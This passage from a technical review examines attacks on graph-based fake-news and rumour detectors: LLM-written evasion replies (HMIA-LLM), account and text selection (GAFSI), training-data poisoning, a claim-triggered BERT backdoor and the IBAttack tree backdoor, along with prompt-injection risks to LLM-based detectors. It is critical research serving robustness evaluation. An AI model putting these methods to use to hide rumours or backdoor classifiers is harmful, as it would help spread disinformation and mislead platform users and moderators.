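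Zeng and colleagues found that popularity had a smaller effect when they attacked GraphSAGE on Politifact. SI2AF succeeded on 44% of fake stories with fewer than 10 sharers, 40% of those with 10 to 99, and 35% of those with 100 or more, compared with 38%, 32% and 24% for the multi-agent attack. They credit SI2AF's wider choice of strategies for its lead on popular stories. Wang and colleagues used a reduced number of accounts, but Zeng and colleagues don't report doing so, and a larger budget may be why both attacks did better on popular stories in their test.

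If the pattern holds on real platforms, rumours are easiest to hide early in their spread, when detection would prevent the most harm.

### What retraining on the attack achieved

Zeng and colleagues also used SI2AF to strengthen the five detectors. They ran the attack on the target stories, kept the added shares in the graph and trained the detectors further with the correct labels. They report that this improved robustness by 41.54% on average.

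An attack lowers the probability that the detector gives to "fake" for a fake story. After retraining, this drop was 41.54% smaller on average, which is not the same as a 41.54% gain in accuracy. If an attack had previously cut the probability from 90% to 40%, a drop of 50 points, an improvement of this size would leave it at about 61%.

The retrained detectors were still vulnerable. On fake Gossipcop stories, SI2AF lowered GAT's average probability from 93.1% to 56.4% and BiGCN's from 83.9% to 53.7%. The averages for the other three detectors fell by about 30 points each.

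All these averages are above 50%, but many individual stories may be below it. If half the stories are at 90% and half at 20%, the average is 55%, yet the detector misses half the stories. Zeng and colleagues don't give success rates for the attacks on the retrained detectors, so it is unclear how many more fake stories those detectors would catch.

The test may also overstate how well the retrained detectors work. Zeng and colleagues train them on the attacked target stories with their true labels, and don't describe a separate set of stories for testing. If they tested on the same stories, the detectors could have done better partly by memorising them. Gosch and colleagues identified this problem in an earlier defence for general graphs.

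### Related attacks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing such attacks for other graph models. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that add new nodes to graphs in general. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) cites *Bots shield fake news*, another attack on fake news detectors that use engagement data.

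*RoBCtrl* (2025) targets a different obstacle for the attacker, the GNN-based detectors that platforms can use to find bots. Before the attack, real users in its data interacted mostly with each other, and bots with other bots. The attack adds links between the two groups, which makes the bots harder to detect while barely changing how many links accounts typically have.

An attacker might get past a bot detector in much the same way, by adding links from the controlled accounts to genuine users. However, those links would use up part of the attack budget and could affect how the rumour detector classifies the accounts' posts.

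## Evasion by adding posts and replies

In a user-post graph, a share adds one edge between an existing account and an existing post, while a reply in a propagation tree adds both a node and an edge. The attacker writes the reply's text and chooses which message it answers, so the attack can change both the text the detector processes and the shape of the tree.

The effect of an added reply depends on the detector. BiGCN represents each node by the text of its message, so the attacker's wording becomes part of the input. UPFD represents each node by its author's past posts, so it ignores the reply's wording but still uses its position in the graph. A user-post graph records only that the account took part, so a reply has the same effect as a share.

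A version of the toy detector that uses replies shows both effects. It gives every message a suspicion value based on its wording, and a post's score is the average of its own suspicion and the mean suspicion of its direct replies. A rumour with a suspicion of 0.8 and ten sceptical replies at 0.9 scores 0.85. If an attacker adds 17 bland replies at 0.1, the mean for the replies drops to just under 0.4 and the post's score to just under 0.6, so the rumour passes. The replying accounts don't need good records, because the detector scores messages only on their wording.

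Now suppose the detector also uses replies to replies. If a reply has answers, its suspicion becomes half its own value plus half the mean of its answers. An attacker who puts the bland messages under the ten sceptical replies can lower each reply's suspicion from 0.9 to 0.5, but no further, however many messages they add. The rumour's score stays at 0.65 or above, so the detector still flags it, although the same text works in another position.

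Two earlier attacks generated text to mislead detectors that don't use a graph. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) trained a program to write comments on news articles, and these comments made five detectors label an article as real 94% of the time on average. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) generated one more post in a malicious account's own style so that a classifier would rate the account as harmless.

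### GAFSI: changing the social record

Zhu and colleagues objected to existing graph attacks because adding or removing edges can visibly break a propagation tree, and because attacks that inject new nodes often generate only vectors, which nobody can turn back into a real account or post.

Their own attack, GAFSI, instead adds entries to the record of who posted what, and each detector builds its graph from the altered record. Each added entry consists of an account the attacker controls, a new post by that account, and the existing message that the post shares. GAFSI chooses the accounts, then the messages they share, then the text of their posts.

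#### Choosing the accounts

GAFSI starts with the target story's propagation tree and represents each post by a vector of its author's past posts. A surrogate GNN classifies the tree. GAFSI then calculates how a small change to each number in the authors' vectors would affect the surrogate's score for the wrong label, and averages the results over the tree:

$$w = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{v} \frac{\partial f_{\text{wrong}}}{\partial x_v} \qquad\qquad s_u = x_u \cdot w$$

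N is the number of nodes in the tree, x_v is the vector of the author of post v, and f_wrong is the surrogate's score for the wrong label. The sum leaves out the story itself. A controlled account u gets a high score s_u if its history has high values for the features that favour the wrong label. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers and w were (0.5, −0.2), an account with the vector (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.38 and one with (0.3, 0.9) would score −0.03.

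With a budget of Δ accounts, GAFSI first shortlists the αΔ accounts with the highest scores, where α is a setting of at least 1. It then chooses from the shortlist using another surrogate, trained on the user-post graph. It calculates how much an edge between each account and the target would increase this surrogate's loss, adds the edge that would increase it most, and repeats until it has chosen Δ accounts.

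The setting α balances the tree and the user-post graph. When it is 1, the tree alone determines which accounts take part, and the attack does poorly against detectors that use a user-post graph. Raising α strengthens the attack against those detectors but weakens it against tree-based ones, until further increases make little difference.

#### Choosing what to share and what to write

Each selected account sends one post, which can share either the story or any post in its tree. GAFSI uses a tree surrogate to find which edge between a new post and an existing one would increase the loss most. It adds that edge and repeats the search until every new post has exactly one parent.

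To choose the text, GAFSI trains another surrogate that uses the posts' wording instead of their authors' histories. GAFSI leaves the new post blank at first and calculates how the post's vector would have to change to favour the wrong label. It then takes a random sample of existing posts, scores each by how well its text matches that change, and copies the text of the highest-scoring one.

#### Results on eight detectors

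Zhu and colleagues trained the detectors on 20% of the stories, used 10% for validation and attacked the remaining 70%. Their success rates include stories that the detector misclassified before the attack. They compared GAFSI with four other attacks, including SGA, which uses gradients in a small part of the graph around the target, and the multi-agent attack of Wang and colleagues. The table gives the results for fake stories.

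| Detector | Politifact: before | Best rival | GAFSI | Gossipcop: before | Best rival | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, user-post graph | 20% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 77% | 57% |
| GraphSAGE, user-post graph | 27% | 84% | 85% | 10% | 37% | 92% |
| GAT, user-post graph | 21% | 68% | 70% | 4% | 40% | 23% |
| DECOR with GCN | 18% | 86% | 92% | 7% | 64% | 78% |
| UPFD with GCN | 26% | 55% | 98% | 2% | 6% | 85% |
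| UPFD with GraphSAGE | 26% | 89% | 96% | 2% | 21% | 68% |
| UPFD with GAT | 27% | 45% | 48% | 2% | 20% | 75% |
| BiGCN | 21% | 31% | 91% | 4% | 8% | 63% |

Against BiGCN on Politifact, GAFSI raised the error rate from 21% to 91%, while the best other attack reached only 31%. Against UPFD with GAT, GAFSI raised the error rate from 27% to 48%, three percentage points more than the best other attack. SGA did better than GAFSI against the GCN and GAT on Gossipcop. Zhu and colleagues explain that SGA concentrates on the user-post graph, while GAFSI has to balance different graphs.

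DECOR is the best test of whether changes to the record carry over to an unfamiliar graph, because it uses a news engagement graph, unlike any of the surrogates. GAFSI made it misclassify 92% of Politifact's fake stories. Getting it to label real stories as fake was much harder, with error rates rising from 10% to 37% on Politifact and from 4% to 24% on Gossipcop. BiGCN was vulnerable in both directions, as its error rate on Politifact's real stories rose from 10% to 92%.

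GAFSI's success rate was lower for stories with more sharers, though the drop was smaller against tree-based detectors. This is a little surprising, because its usual budget grows with the number of sharers. The rate may have fallen because a larger budget forces the attacker to use less suitable accounts.

#### What the accounts, positions and text each contribute

The rival attacks determine only which accounts to connect to a story. To complete them, Zhu and colleagues attached empty posts to the story's tree at random. GAFSI's lead over these attacks could therefore have several causes, which further tests help to separate.

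The next table shows the effect of accounts and positions on UPFD, which ignores the text of the added posts. The table covers fake and real stories together, and its SGA column averages SGA's separate rates for the two.

| Dataset and detector | SGA's accounts, random positions | GAFSI's accounts, random positions | GAFSI's accounts, all sharing the story itself | GAFSI's accounts and positions |
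|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, UPFD with GCN | 35% | 37% | 79% | 84% |
| Politifact, UPFD with GraphSAGE | 81% | 86% | 81% | 90% |
| Politifact, UPFD with GAT | 43% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GCN | 9% | 39% | 82% | 84% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GraphSAGE | 37% | 61% | 63% | 68% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GAT | 32% | 62% | 56% | 70% |

Where the accounts posted made the biggest difference against the GCN version. On Politifact, GAFSI's accounts did little better than SGA's when both posted in random positions, but having every account share the story directly raised the success rate from 37% to 79%. GAFSI's search for the best positions added only another five percentage points. A rival attack that shared the story directly might therefore have come close to GAFSI. The choice of accounts mattered most against the other two versions on Gossipcop.

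Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the text on detectors that do use the posts' wording, including versions of UPFD that they retrained for this purpose:

| Dataset and detector | Before the attack | Empty posts | Randomly copied text | Text chosen by GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, BiGCN | 12% | 14% | 20% | 91% |
| Politifact, UPFD with GCN | 10% | 13% | 19% | 95% |
| Politifact, UPFD with GraphSAGE | 11% | 13% | 14% | 68% |
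| Politifact, UPFD with GAT | 11% | 12% | 12% | 48% |
| Gossipcop, BiGCN | 4% | 12% | 12% | 71% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GCN | 3% | 4% | 17% | 70% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GraphSAGE | 2% | 2% | 20% | 27% |
| Gossipcop, UPFD with GAT | 2% | 2% | 25% | 39% |

Adding empty posts had almost no effect on BiGCN's error rate on Politifact, and adding randomly copied text had only a small effect, but well-chosen text raised the error rate to 91%. Changing the tree's shape is therefore not enough to mislead this detector, and GAFSI probably beat the best rival by 60 points mainly because the rivals' posts were empty. Text mattered less against UPFD with GraphSAGE on Gossipcop, where GAFSI's choice was only seven points better than random text.

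#### How "black-box" the attack is

GAFSI's attacker doesn't know the detector's design, but its surrogate models are trained on the same 20% of stories as the detectors, only about 63 on Politifact and 1,093 on Gossipcop. Models trained on the same 63 stories are likely to pick up some of the same accidental patterns, and an attack guided by the surrogates' gradients would exploit them.

Le and colleagues make the same assumption. They argue that attackers and defenders will often train on the same stories because reliably labelled fake news is scarce and fact-checkers usually publish it. This is reasonable for a detector that learns from public fact-checks, but less so for one that learns from a platform's own moderation decisions. Zhu and colleagues did not try surrogates trained on different stories, so their results show how well the attack works when the attacker knows the detector's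 training data but not its design.

The budget is also large, equal to the story's original number of sharers. If each sharer is one node, about half of BiGCN's average over the tree comes directly from the attacker's posts. Success rates grew more slowly as the budget increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the accounts chosen later have less influence, and that adding more accounts may dilute the effect of each one.

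### HMIA-LLM: replies that don't resemble the post

Luo and colleagues consider surrogate-based attacks impractical because they depend on choosing a suitable surrogate. Their 2024 attack, HMIA-LLM, uses a large language model to write replies to a rumour. They tested it and three other attacks on four detectors and three datasets, and found that HMIA-LLM substantially weakened the detectors.

*SINCon* describes the procedure and applies it again to test a defence:

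1. The language model, in this case GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives the source post and writes a reply meant to have little similarity to it.
2. If the similarity is still above 0.35, the model rewrites the reply.
3. The attacker attaches the reply to the message with the highest influence score.
4. If the detector now labels the tree a non-rumour, the attack stops. Otherwise it starts again with a new reply, up to a limit of 50.

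#### The influence score

The score is based on how many links a message and its neighbours have:

$$I_u = \sqrt{d_u\, d_v}, \qquad v \in \mathcal{N}(u) \cup \{u\}$$

Here d_u is the number of links that message u has, and v is either one of its neighbours or u itself. Suppose a source post has 40 direct replies and nobody has answered any of them. The formula gives 40 for the source post paired with itself, 6.3 for the source post paired with a reply, and 1 for a reply paired with itself. *SINCon* doesn't specify how to combine these values into one score per message, but the source post scores highest whether one adds them, averages them or takes the largest.

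In a two-layer GNN, a message attached to the source post affects all 40 replies, while one attached to a reply affects only that reply and the source post. A GCN partly offsets the advantage of attaching to the source post by giving less weight to each link of a well-connected node.

In this example, the attack would attach every message to the source post, since each one raises the post's score further. GAFSI's tests suggest that this position works well against some detectors. Sharing the story itself worked far better than a random position against UPFD with GCN, but no better or only slightly better against the GraphSAGE and GAT versions.

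#### Why low similarity might help

HMIA-LLM tries to reduce homophily, which *SINCon* measures as the similarity between the source post and the other messages:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{root}}(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \text{sim}(x_j, x_1)$$

In this formula, n is the number of messages in the tree, x_1 is the source post, and sim is cosine similarity. A post with 20 replies at a similarity of 0.6 has a value of 0.57. Adding 50 replies at 0.2 lowers it to 0.31.

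A detector learns from trees in which most replies are about the source post. When it mixes each message's vector with those of its neighbours, the replies reinforce the evidence they share, such as doubts about the claim. Unrelated replies dilute this evidence and produce combinations of vectors that were rare in training, which makes the detector's predictions less reliable.

This explains why the detector might make more errors, but not why it should label rumours as non-rumours. HMIA-LLM, unlike GAFSI, doesn't select its text to favour that label. The result for randomly copied text also casts doubt on the explanation, because much of that text presumably had little to do with the target story, yet it raised BiGCN's error rate on Politifact only from 12% to 20%. *SINCon* doesn't compare dissimilar replies with ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much of the attack's effect comes from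 lower homophily.

#### Results on three detectors

*SINCon* tests BiGCN and two newer detectors, GACL and GARD. GACL trains on deliberately altered examples to resist noise and attacks. GARD also learns, without labels, how meaning changes as a discussion develops. The table shows the detectors' accuracy without added defence.

| Detector | Twitter: before | After | Weibo: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
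| BiGCN | 89.8% | 76.0% | 91.4% | 64.6% |
| GACL | 87.5% | 53.5% | 92.0% | 49.3% |
| GARD | 89.2% | 68.5% | 93.1% | 71.9% |

These figures probably understate the damage, because the attack changes only rumours, which make up about half of each dataset. If the accuracies cover all test posts, as seems likely, the attack on BiGCN hid about 27% of all rumours on Twitter and 54% on Weibo, in addition to those the detector already missed. For GACL, the shares were about 68% and 86%, making it the most vulnerable of the three detectors, although it was designed to resist attacks.

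Fifty messages are a small addition to an average tree, which has 1,111 posts on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, but a few huge trees raise these averages. The smallest trees have only ten posts, so the attacker could write five-sixths of the messages in them. *SINCon* doesn't give results by tree size, so small trees may account for much of the attack's success.

#### What the attacker needs to see

As *SINCon* describes the attack, the attacker uses the detector's verdict only to decide when to stop, not to choose the text or position of the replies. The attacker therefore needs at most 50 verdicts per rumour and no probabilities, whereas AdRumor-RL may require 80,000 rankings. The attack also never removes a message to try another, which makes it one of the few that wouldn't need a private copy of the detector. But it assumes that the attacker can find out the verdict after every reply, and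 that the platform leaves the rumour online in the meantime.

In a second set of tests, the attacker prepared messages on one detector and used them on another. Messages prepared on BiGCN or GACL lowered GARD's accuracy on Weibo by only 1.6 and 3.4 points, compared with 21.2 points for messages prepared on GARD itself. This may be because BiGCN and GACL changed their classifications early, so the attack stopped before it had added enough messages to change GARD's.

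On Weibo, messages prepared on GACL and GARD lowered BiGCN's accuracy by 33.7 and 34.6 points, but messages prepared on BiGCN itself lowered it by only 26.8. This is harder to explain, because an attacker who sees the target's own verdicts can keep going until the target makes a mistake, and so should do at least as well. The detectors' accuracy before the attack varies slightly from test to test, which suggests that the team retrained them each time. Differences of a few points between attacks may therefore come from variation in the training or in the generated replies.

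### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Efficient attack model targeting GNN-based rumor detectors* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EAT-GNN, an attack that injects fake nodes without using a language model. One small neural network generates a fake node's vector from the target story, its neighbours and its label. Another scores the possible links and picks the most disruptive ones.

The table compares the average success rates of GAFSI and HMIA-LLM on fake stories. Both attacks target the same six detectors: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, and UPFD with each of these three.

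| Attack | Politifact | Gossipcop | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAFSI | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| HMIA-LLM | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| EAT-GNN | 92% | 91% | 90% |

GAFSI and HMIA-LLM had the same average success rate on Weibo but did best against different detectors. GAFSI misled the GCN on 100% of fake stories and the GAT on 63%, while HMIA-LLM misled them on 78% and 89%. Neither attack can therefore reliably replace the other when testing a new detector. HMIA-LLM was also adapted somewhat, because Luo and colleagues designed it for reply trees rather than user-post graphs.

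EAT-GNN generates vectors that may not correspond to any text or account, which was one of Zhu's objections to node injection. Its results therefore show how sensitive the detectors are to false node data, but are weaker evidence of what someone with a few accounts could achieve. Its average lead over the strongest rival, IBAttack, was also only three points on Politifact and five on Gossipcop.

Fan and colleagues also report that EAT-GNN is about a hundred times faster than existing attacks, taking 0.005 seconds per Politifact story compared with 0.5 seconds for GAFSI. Their times for GAFSI and two other attacks are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, so they may have been measured on different hardware from EAT-GNN's, although this would hardly explain the whole difference.

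#### Comments written by language models

Most of the newer attacks that use language models target detectors that take an article and a list of comments but no reply tree. Wei and colleagues cite several in their survey. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) guide the language model with explanations of the detector's verdicts, and Underwood and colleagues (2026) try to make the comments more realistic. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) generates misleading comments mainly to train a more robust detector.

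These attacks change what commenters appear to think, but not who replied to whom. Their success rates can't simply be applied to a detector such as BiGCN, in which a comment's effect also depends on its position in the reply tree. GAFSI's results suggest that text still matters more than position for BiGCN.

Someone who posts a rumour can also reword the post itself. TREPAT, an attack by Przybyła and colleagues, uses language models to rephrase a text while preserving its meaning. They tested it only on text classifiers, but BiGCN might also be vulnerable because it attaches the source post's features to every node in the tree, so rewording that post would change the data at every node.

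#### Networks of agents

Language models can also run whole accounts. Wei and colleagues describe simulations in which these accounts coordinate their posts and comments over many rounds. Such accounts could respond to genuine users as a discussion develops, whereas GAFSI and HMIA-LLM add messages to a tree that is already complete.

Researchers seem to have tested these networks mainly on bot detectors. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) presents GraphMind, a simulated network of human-like agents, and compares it with earlier simulations, including one with 1,000 agents and 50 rounds of interaction. The detectors, including a GCN and a GAT, were trained on an existing collection of Twitter bots and then tested on the simulated agents. This tests whether a platform would notice the controlled accounts, but not whether their replies could hide a rumour.

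Detectors that use language models may also be open to attack through instructions hidden in replies. In the 2026 system of Tao, Wang and Jiang, a language model receives the chain of posts from the source down to each reply, so any reply that an attacker adds becomes part of its input. Wei and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in a text can mislead language models that check claims. Neither GAFSI nor HMIA-LLM uses such instructions.

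## Poisoning the training data and planting backdoors

An evasion attacker only needs to reach the post being judged, while a poisoning attacker needs access to the training data, and many poisoning methods also require control over its labels. The only published attack that has poisoned graph-based rumour detectors, a backdoor called IBAttack, assumes that the attacker already has both this access and control over the labels.

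### Routes into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that most poisoning research assumes access to the training set. They found two ways an outsider could get that access.

One attack exploits datasets that list web addresses of images, each with a fixed caption or label. Users often download the images years later, after some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two of these datasets would have cost $60, and some known attacks require no more than that share.

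A rumour collection published as a list of post IDs would have a milder form of this weakness. After the curator has labelled a thread and before a researcher downloads it, an attacker can't replace a stranger's post but can add replies or delete their own. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content, with each item, and six of the ten datasets now do so. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized image, and would presumably fail on a reply thread whenever an ordinary user deleted a comment.

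The second route exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the site's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before its turn gets the edit into the snapshot, even if an editor reverts it soon after. A platform that copies threads for training before removing the bots' replies would have the same problem. Waiting longer to copy threads would help, but the detector would then learn about new rumours later.

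Neither route gives the attacker control over labels. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

The labels in the standard rumour collections are hard for an attacker to alter, because most come from fact-checkers, journalists or moderators. User reports would be much easier to manipulate. *SpamDam* (2024) tests this on a text-message spam filter trained on user reports. The attacker inserts a single word, such as "google", into harmless messages and reports them as spam. The retrained filter then flags other harmless messages that contain the word, while its overall accuracy hardly changes. In another version, the attacker reports real spam that contains the word, so all the labels are correct. A rumour detector trained on user reports could be open to similar attacks, which would make it flag true posts as rumours.

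An attacker could also supply the finished model. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uploads a backdoored text classifier to a public repository. The trigger is a factual claim. The attacker groups the training texts by the claims they make, changes the labels of one group and trains the model on the result. The model then gives the attacker's label to any later text that makes that claim, without anyone having to insert anything into the text.

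Song and colleagues tested the attack on BERT using a collection of COVID-19 news. Even without one of its two training stages, the attack changed the verdict on 82% of the targeted texts, while ordinary accuracy was 97.0% with or without the backdoor. The targeted claims have to appear in the training data, so the attack suits recurring rumours better than new ones. It also requires control of the whole training process, so someone who only runs a few accounts cannot carry it out.

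### Poisoning without a trigger

Researchers seem never to have tested global poisoning, label flipping or clean-label poisoning on graph-based rumour detectors. The closest work is a short position paper by Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*. Their attacker wants a continuously retrained detector to label a particular true article as fake, but cannot alter the article itself.

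They compared two ways of adding mislabelled examples to the training data. The first adds examples that the detector classifies with high confidence, but gives them the opposite label. The second adds copies of the target with the wrong label. Misleading a simple model, which could only place a single dividing line between the classes, took fewer examples of the first kind than of the second. A slightly more flexible model could fit examples of the first kind and still classify the target correctly, but the mislabelled copies misled it.

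The experiment's "articles" were 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, split into two classes at 0.5. The results show that a model's flexibility can affect which poisoning attack works, but they give almost no indication of how many false labels a real detector would tolerate. Siciliano and colleagues left real news collections and GNNs to future work. Two years earlier, *Vulnerabilities Assessment of Deep Learning-Based Fake News Checker Under Poisoning Attacks* (Campanile, Cantiello and colleagues, 2021) outlined a plan to test a text-based checker with poisoned word vectors.

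Results from other fields suggest that the gap matters. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate makes spam filters significantly less accurate. The survey also describes an experiment in which neural networks fitted random labels with no training errors but failed on new data. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

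*Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents a poisoning attack on models that classify whole graphs, as most rumour detectors do with propagation trees.

### How IBAttack plants its trigger

Jin and colleagues published IBAttack in 2025 as the first backdoor attack on detectors that use propagation trees. Earlier graph backdoors mostly use a subgraph as the trigger, a small pattern of connected nodes. Jin and colleagues give several reasons why this suits trees badly:

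- New links between existing replies break the tree structure.
- A pattern of fixed size is a poor fit for trees whose sizes vary so widely.
- The replies in a tree all discuss the same post, so new links between them barely change the tree's overall representation.

IBAttack's trigger is a set of separate new replies, each attached to a different existing message. The number of replies, M, depends on the size of the tree. The attack works as follows:

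1. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on the clean dataset.
2. They train a generator, a small neural network that takes the vector of an existing message and produces the vector of a trigger reply to it.
3. They randomly select 5% of the training trees that don't already have the target label.
4. In each selected tree, they choose the M messages with the highest importance scores, where M is 10% of the number of nodes, and attach one generated reply to each.
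5. They change the tree's label to the target label and put the tree back into the training set.
6. After someone has trained a detector on this data, the attacker uses the same generator to add trigger replies to a new post. This time M is 20% of the number of nodes.

On Twitter16, 5% is about 25 trees, with an average of about 25 added replies each. On Twitter15, it is about 45 trees. On PHEME, it is about 96 trees, and the average tree needs only three added replies.

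#### The generator and the similarity constraint

For a message with vector x_v, the generator computes the reply's vector as

$$x_u = \sigma(W_1 x_v + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are its parameters, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\big[\log f_{y} - \log f_{y_t}\big] + \alpha \sum_{(u,v)} \max\big(0,\ T - \text{sim}(x_u, x_v)\big)$$

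The part in brackets is the attack loss. f_y is the surrogate's score for the tree's true label once the trigger is in place, and f_yt is its score for the target label. If these are 0.8 and 0.1, the attack loss is about 2.1. If the generator's replies change them to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss falls to about −1.3.

The rest of the sum penalises replies that are too unlike the messages they answer. sim is cosine similarity, T is the required minimum and α sets the weight of the penalty. With T at 0.8, a reply with a similarity of 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.2, while one with a similarity of 0.9 adds nothing. Jin and colleagues took the idea from *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* and describe it as a constraint, but the penalty doesn't strictly enforce the minimum. The generator can still produce a less similar reply if that lowers the attack loss enough.

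#### Where the replies go

The importance score of a message v is

$$S(v) = \beta\,\text{sim}(x_{\text{root}}, x_v) + (1-\beta)\,\varphi_c(v)$$

Here x_root is the vector of the source post, φ_c(v) measures how well connected the message is, usually by its number of links, and β sets the balance between similarity to the source post and connectedness. A message scores high if it resembles the source post, is well connected, or both.

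This doesn't match the reasons Jin and colleagues give for the two measures. They argue that messages with few links are easier to influence, and that messages unlike the source post are more likely to affect the graph. Both reasons would favour low scores. The mismatch matters little in practice, because choosing the positions at random works nearly as well.

### The features do most of the work

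Jin and colleagues compared IBAttack with five general graph backdoors, using a GCN as the detector. They did not require those five to keep the tree structure intact. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered posts that received the target label.

| Attack | Trigger | Twitter16 | Twitter15 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-B | Random subgraph | 0.99% | 0.54% | 2.09% |
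| MIA | New links between the most important nodes | 7.90% | 4.32% | 2.17% |
| TRAP | Changes to links, chosen with gradients | 0.01% | 0.31% | 1.04% |
| Motif | Subgraph chosen by how often it occurs | 11.57% | 17.50% | 68.80% |
| GTA | Subgraph with generated features | 96.30% | 95.88% | 96.28% |
| IBAttack, random features | Separate replies | 0.14% | 1.62% | 0.50% |
| IBAttack, random positions | Separate replies | 98.02% | 95.38% | 98.90% |
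| IBAttack | Separate replies | 100% | 99.89% | 99.33% |

GTA is an exception to the argument that subgraph triggers don't work on trees. It also generates features for its trigger, and it succeeded about 96% of the time on every dataset. IBAttack's main advantages over GTA are that it leaves a valid tree and reduces accuracy on clean posts less. GTA lowered that accuracy by 7.09 percentage points on Twitter15 and 5.66 on PHEME. IBAttack lowered it by 1.37 points on Twitter15 and 0.25 on Twitter16, and on PHEME accuracy rose slightly.

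In the version with random features, each trigger reply has the vector of a randomly chosen message from the same tree. These vectors share no pattern that a detector could learn to associate with the target label. The near-zero success rates therefore don't show that a simpler trigger, such as one phrase repeated in every reply, would fail.

The rates also suggest that Jin and colleagues left out posts that the detector misclassified without the trigger. The GCN was only 83% accurate on PHEME, so it would normally label far more than 0.5% of rumours as non-rumours without an attack. Leaving those posts out would make the figures a better measure of the attack's effect than the success rates for GAFSI, which include mistakes the detector made before the attack.

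#### Other detectors

| Detector | Twitter16: success | Accuracy lost | Twitter15: success | Accuracy lost | PHEME: success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 100% | 0.25 | 99.89% | 1.37 | 99.33% | −0.29 |
| GAT | 68.34% | 1.84 | 86.14% | 3.54 | 99.50% | 1.36 |
| GraphSAGE | 96.97% | 0.67 | 95.60% | −0.78 | 100% | 0.10 |
| BiGCN | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | −1.18 | 99.32% | 0.11 |
| EBGCN | 99.63% | 0.26 | 99.98% | 0.79 | 99.50% | 3.22 |

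The attack was least successful against GAT on the two Twitter collections. Jin and colleagues explain that IBAttack always adds replies at the outer edge of the tree, and that GAT's attention tends to give such nodes little weight. If so, it is unclear why GAT did no better than the other detectors on PHEME. Jin and colleagues suggest that PHEME is easier to attack because it has only two labels.

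EBGCN was designed to give less weight to unreliable edges, but it offered almost no protection. It estimates an edge's reliability from the difference between the two messages' vectors, so it should rate edges as reliable when replies resemble their parents. Jin and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity constraint, although their main comparisons don't include a version of IBAttack without that constraint.

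The losses in clean accuracy are mostly too small to attract attention. The Twitter16 test set has about 164 trees, so a loss of 1.84 points means three more mistakes. A platform that retrains its detector regularly would probably see larger changes from one version to the next.

### How much of the success comes from the poisoning?

The generator learns to mislead a surrogate model trained on clean data. Its replies are therefore designed to change the classification made by a detector with no backdoor, as in an evasion attack. This effect alone could account for part of the near-100% success rate.

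Adding the same replies to posts judged by a clean detector would separate their effect from that of the poisoning. Jin and colleagues varied the share of poisoned trees on Twitter16, but the lowest share they compared was 1%, so the comparison includes no clean detector. The attack succeeded more often as the share rose, though each increase added less, so the poisoning does contribute something.

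Against BiGCN, success increased when Jin and colleagues used more trigger replies at deployment but decreased when they used more during training. This is further evidence that the replies do not work purely by evasion, because evasion alone shouldn't depend on the number used in training. One possible explanation is that a detector trained on small triggers has to become very sensitive to them, so a larger trigger at deployment has a large effect. This would be a good reason to use 10% in training and 20% at deployment.

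IBAttack's trigger requires many replies. An average Twitter16 tree has 251 nodes, so the attacker has to add about 50 replies to each rumour they want to hide. HMIA-LLM has a limit of 50 messages and needs no access to training data. If IBAttack's replies worked almost as well on a clean detector, there would be little reason to poison one.

### Vectors that nobody has written

To post IBAttack's trigger replies, an attacker would first have to turn their vectors into text, which may be difficult. In BiGCN, for example, Bian and colleagues represent each message by scores for 5,000 words, which depend on how often a word occurs in the message and how rare it is elsewhere. These scores are never negative, and they are zero for every word that the message doesn't contain. The generator's formula allows vectors that no reply could have, with negative numbers or small positive scores for thousands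 of words at once.

Work on other graphs suggests that readable triggers are possible. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* that real attackers can't directly edit the vectors inside a model, and present TAGBD, an attack that changes only text. TAGBD selects training nodes whose class is hard for a surrogate model to predict, generates a vector for each, and uses a language decoder to turn the vector into words. The attack either replaces the node's original text with these words or appends them as a short addition. Its best success rate was above 99.8% on each of three citation networks.

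The result doesn't transfer directly to rumour detection. TAGBD edits the text of the node that the model classifies, which for a rumour would mean rewriting the source post, whereas IBAttack has to influence the verdict through replies written by other accounts. A fair test would use trigger replies written by a language model, convert them back into vectors with the detector's own method, and measure how often they still work.

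### Two datasets test hiding, and one tests framing

Jin and colleagues use "non-rumour" or "false rumour" as the target label, because attackers generally want rumours to escape detection. This reason fits Twitter16 and PHEME, where the target is "non-rumour", but not Twitter15. The target there is "false rumour", so the attack makes the detector label posts as false rumours when they are true, unverified or not rumours.

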